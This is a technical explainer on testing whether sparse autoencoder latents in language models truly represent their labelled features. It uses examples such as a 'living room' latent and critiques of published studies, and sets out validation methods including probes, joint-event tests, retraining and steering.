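Kantamneni and colleagues learned more about what latents represent by studying them individually. Latent 122774 had the label "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". It detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.) On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

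The result shows that the label is wrong, but not necessarily that the latent failed to recover a feature. The network may represent the English phrase separately, in which case the latent could have recovered that narrower feature perfectly. Or the network may have a general living-room feature that the latent detects only in English.

Other labels were wrong. A latent labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. A high AUC could also be misleading. One latent distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI text in that dataset was more likely to end with a full stop.

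### Latents that never fire for their matched feature

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that up to 77% of the recovered features in a poor SAE are "causally inert", meaning that the matching latent never fires when the feature is present. The study has a single author, and nearly all of its evidence comes from a toy model with 22 well-represented features in 8 dimensions.

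The 77% figure is wrong as stated. It refers to 17 of 22 features matched to their nearest latent, but only one of those 17 matches passed the recovery threshold, a cosine of 0.9. When Bal retrained the SAEs with fully deterministic code, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. The poor type of SAE also recovered 82% of the features, compared with about 11% in earlier runs with the same settings.

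All five inert cases in the second run have the same cause. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, which fired for one feature and stayed off for the other. Bal matched directions by absolute cosine, so both features counted as recovered. Peng and colleagues' definition keeps the sign, so the inert matches would not have counted under it.

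The study still supports measuring how often a latent fires on inputs that contain the feature before interpreting a match between directions. This check is useful and takes little effort. The opposite pairs also show that a latent's direction can be useful even when its firing pattern isn't. Setting the latent to zero had no effect on the missing feature because the latent was already off, but subtracting its direction from the activation vector strongly increased that feature in the output.

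Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Only seven had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the estimated concept direction, and one of these latents never fired. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either a poor dictionary or poorly estimated concept directions could explain these results.

### Testing one latent

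To test the living-room latent's label more completely, a researcher should first write down exactly what the label predicts, including whether it covers text in other languages. The researcher should then test those predictions on new texts, because the texts that suggested the label will naturally support it.

#### Comparing the gate with a sparse coder

The encoder may have missed a feature that the dictionary contains. To find out, the researcher keeps the decoder fixed and runs a sparse coder on every test input. There is also a quick version for one silent latent, which applies the earlier gain formula to the residual r. If w is the latent's decoder direction, turning the latent on while leaving the others alone lowers the cost by

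max(0, w·r − λ)²

A TopK gate has no λ, so the researcher has to turn off another latent first and compare the two errors.

If the sparse coder turns the living-room latent on where the encoder left it off, the error is probably in the encoder, and the sparse coder may be the better detector. If both leave it off, the cause is in the dictionary, the label or the network. Sometimes the two codes have almost the same loss, so the activation vector doesn't determine whether the latent should be on, and an inactive latent is weak evidence about the feature. The sparse coder can also be wrong. On Pythia, Nelson and colleagues' greedy coder gave less consistent results between runs than the encoders did.

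#### Searching for missed cases

The researcher should look for texts that mention a living room but don't activate the latent. Translations, synonyms, misspellings and unusual contexts are good places to start. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can then show whether the concept is still readable from the activation vector.

If a probe trained on English and other languages also fails on the French texts, the network may not represent the concept linearly at that layer, and a narrower label is appropriate. If the probe succeeds, the researcher should check which other latents fire and whether their directions overlap with the probe's. A large overlap suggests absorption, which the researcher can test as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

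A latent can miss some examples of a feature even if a test finds no misses. If the latent fires on all of n randomly chosen examples of the feature, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 examples. This bound applies only to texts like those in the sample.

Measuring false alarms also requires a realistic sample. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of every 10,000 texts, and its latent fires on all of those texts and on 0.1% of the others. The AUC is above 0.999, but only 9% of the texts on which the latent fires contain the concept.

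#### Testing joint events

A gate that works when one feature is active can fail when several are, as in the example of five rays in a plane. Nobody can make a language model activate exactly one feature, but a researcher can test for this failure by varying two concepts independently. For example, four versions of a sentence could mention a living room, a fire, both or neither. A latent for living rooms should be active on both versions that mention a living room, with or without the fire.

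The same four sentences also provide a test of the linear model. If the two concepts simply add their directions, and nothing else changes, then

x(both) − x(living room) − x(fire) + x(neither)

should be close to zero at comparable token positions. A large remainder has several possible explanations, such as a separate feature for house fires or a change in the strength of one concept caused by the other. It would make it risky to predict the latent's behaviour on combinations from its behaviour on single concepts.

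The contrast should also include concepts that usually occur with living rooms, such as sofas. If the latent fires on sofas without living rooms, or doesn't fire on living rooms without sofas, it may represent a mixture of the two concepts.

#### Training other SAEs

Next, the researcher trains SAEs with other seeds, widths and values of k, and looks in each for a latent that matches the original in both direction and firing pattern. If most of them contain a match, the original latent is unlikely to be an accident of training, but the SAEs could still share an error.

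A missing match is also ambiguous, because k may be too small or the feature too rare to get a latent every time. This comparison should include Korznikov and colleagues' baselines. If an SAE with random encoder rows has a latent that detects living rooms equally well, good detection is not evidence that training found the feature.

#### Changing the direction

The last test changes activation vectors and measures the effect on the model's predictions. If a latent represents living rooms, adding its direction to the activation vectors while the model processes a text about a house should make words connected with living rooms more likely, without much effect on unrelated predictions. The effect should be larger than when adding random directions of the same length. A better comparison is with the average difference between activation vectors with and without the concept, which requires no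 SAE.

The researcher should also remove the component along this direction, including on inputs where the latent is inactive. If removing it from French texts also impairs the model's predictions about the living room, the network uses the direction more widely than the latent's activity suggests.

Adding a latent's direction to a model's activations can have the expected effect even if the latent doesn't represent a single feature. For example, a merged "living room and sofa" direction would also produce text about living rooms. To test for this, a researcher can take two texts that differ only in the room and swap only the component of their activations along the latent's direction. If the latent represents only the room, the model's answers about the room should change, but its answers about the furniture should not.

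### Three kinds of claim

The results of these tests support different claims about the latent.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing the direction has the predicted effect, and a larger one than control directions do | It is a useful direction |
| The latent has high precision and recall on new text with realistic frequencies, including joint events and unusual contexts | It is a detector on this distribution |
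| Exchanging only the component along the direction changes later predictions as expected, both on single and on joint events, and the direction recurs in other SAEs | It corresponds to a variable that the network uses for the tested task |

A latent can have a useful direction without being a good detector, as Bal's opposite pairs show. Even a good detector may not correspond to anything the network uses, because an activation vector can contain readable information that no later layer uses. The claim that a latent represents a variable the network uses needs the most evidence, and it covers only the computations that the researcher tested. It doesn't require the latent to be a perfect detector, since the network may use the latent's direction on inputs where the latent is inactive.

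Kantamneni and colleagues' results support calling latent 122774 a detector of the English phrase "living room" on data like theirs. They didn't intervene on the latent's direction, so there is no basis yet for either of the other two claims.

### Latents as sources of hypotheses

A latent can be useful even if it fails all of these tests. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks by whether the researcher knows the relevant concept in advance. To detect or steer a known concept, the researcher can collect examples and train a method for that purpose, which often works better than an SAE. SAEs have a clearer advantage when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts.

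They give examples from fairness and medicine. An SAE might reveal an unexpected concept that biases a model's outputs, or one that predicts a health outcome. It might also show that an existing medical model relies on a spurious correlation. They argue that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts and needn't discourage this kind of work.

Discovery doesn't require the SAE's latents to be as accurate, because the final claim doesn't have to depend on them. Suppose a latent that fires on mentions of night shifts predicts poor health in a set of medical notes. The researcher can define "mentions night shifts", label new notes by hand and test the relationship without the SAE. If the latent misses some cases or mixes in another concept, the new labels can correct the error.

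Kantamneni and colleagues found two problems in datasets this way. They used the punctuation latent to find the difference in how human and AI texts ended. Another latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from that dataset, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases.

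But Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems. These cases show that SAEs can generate good hypotheses, but not that SAEs were necessary. They still see a possible advantage in SAEs, which provide many separate candidates, whereas a single classifier provides only one broad direction.

Testing many latents also increases the risk of false discoveries. If none of 131,072 latents were related to a health outcome, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 6,500 apparent relationships. Researchers therefore need to correct for the number of tests and confirm any result on new data.

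Recovery failures also affect which hypotheses a researcher sees. Rare features may have no latent, and an absorbed general feature may appear only as scattered special cases. So even if no latent predicts an outcome, a concept missing from the dictionary might predict it.
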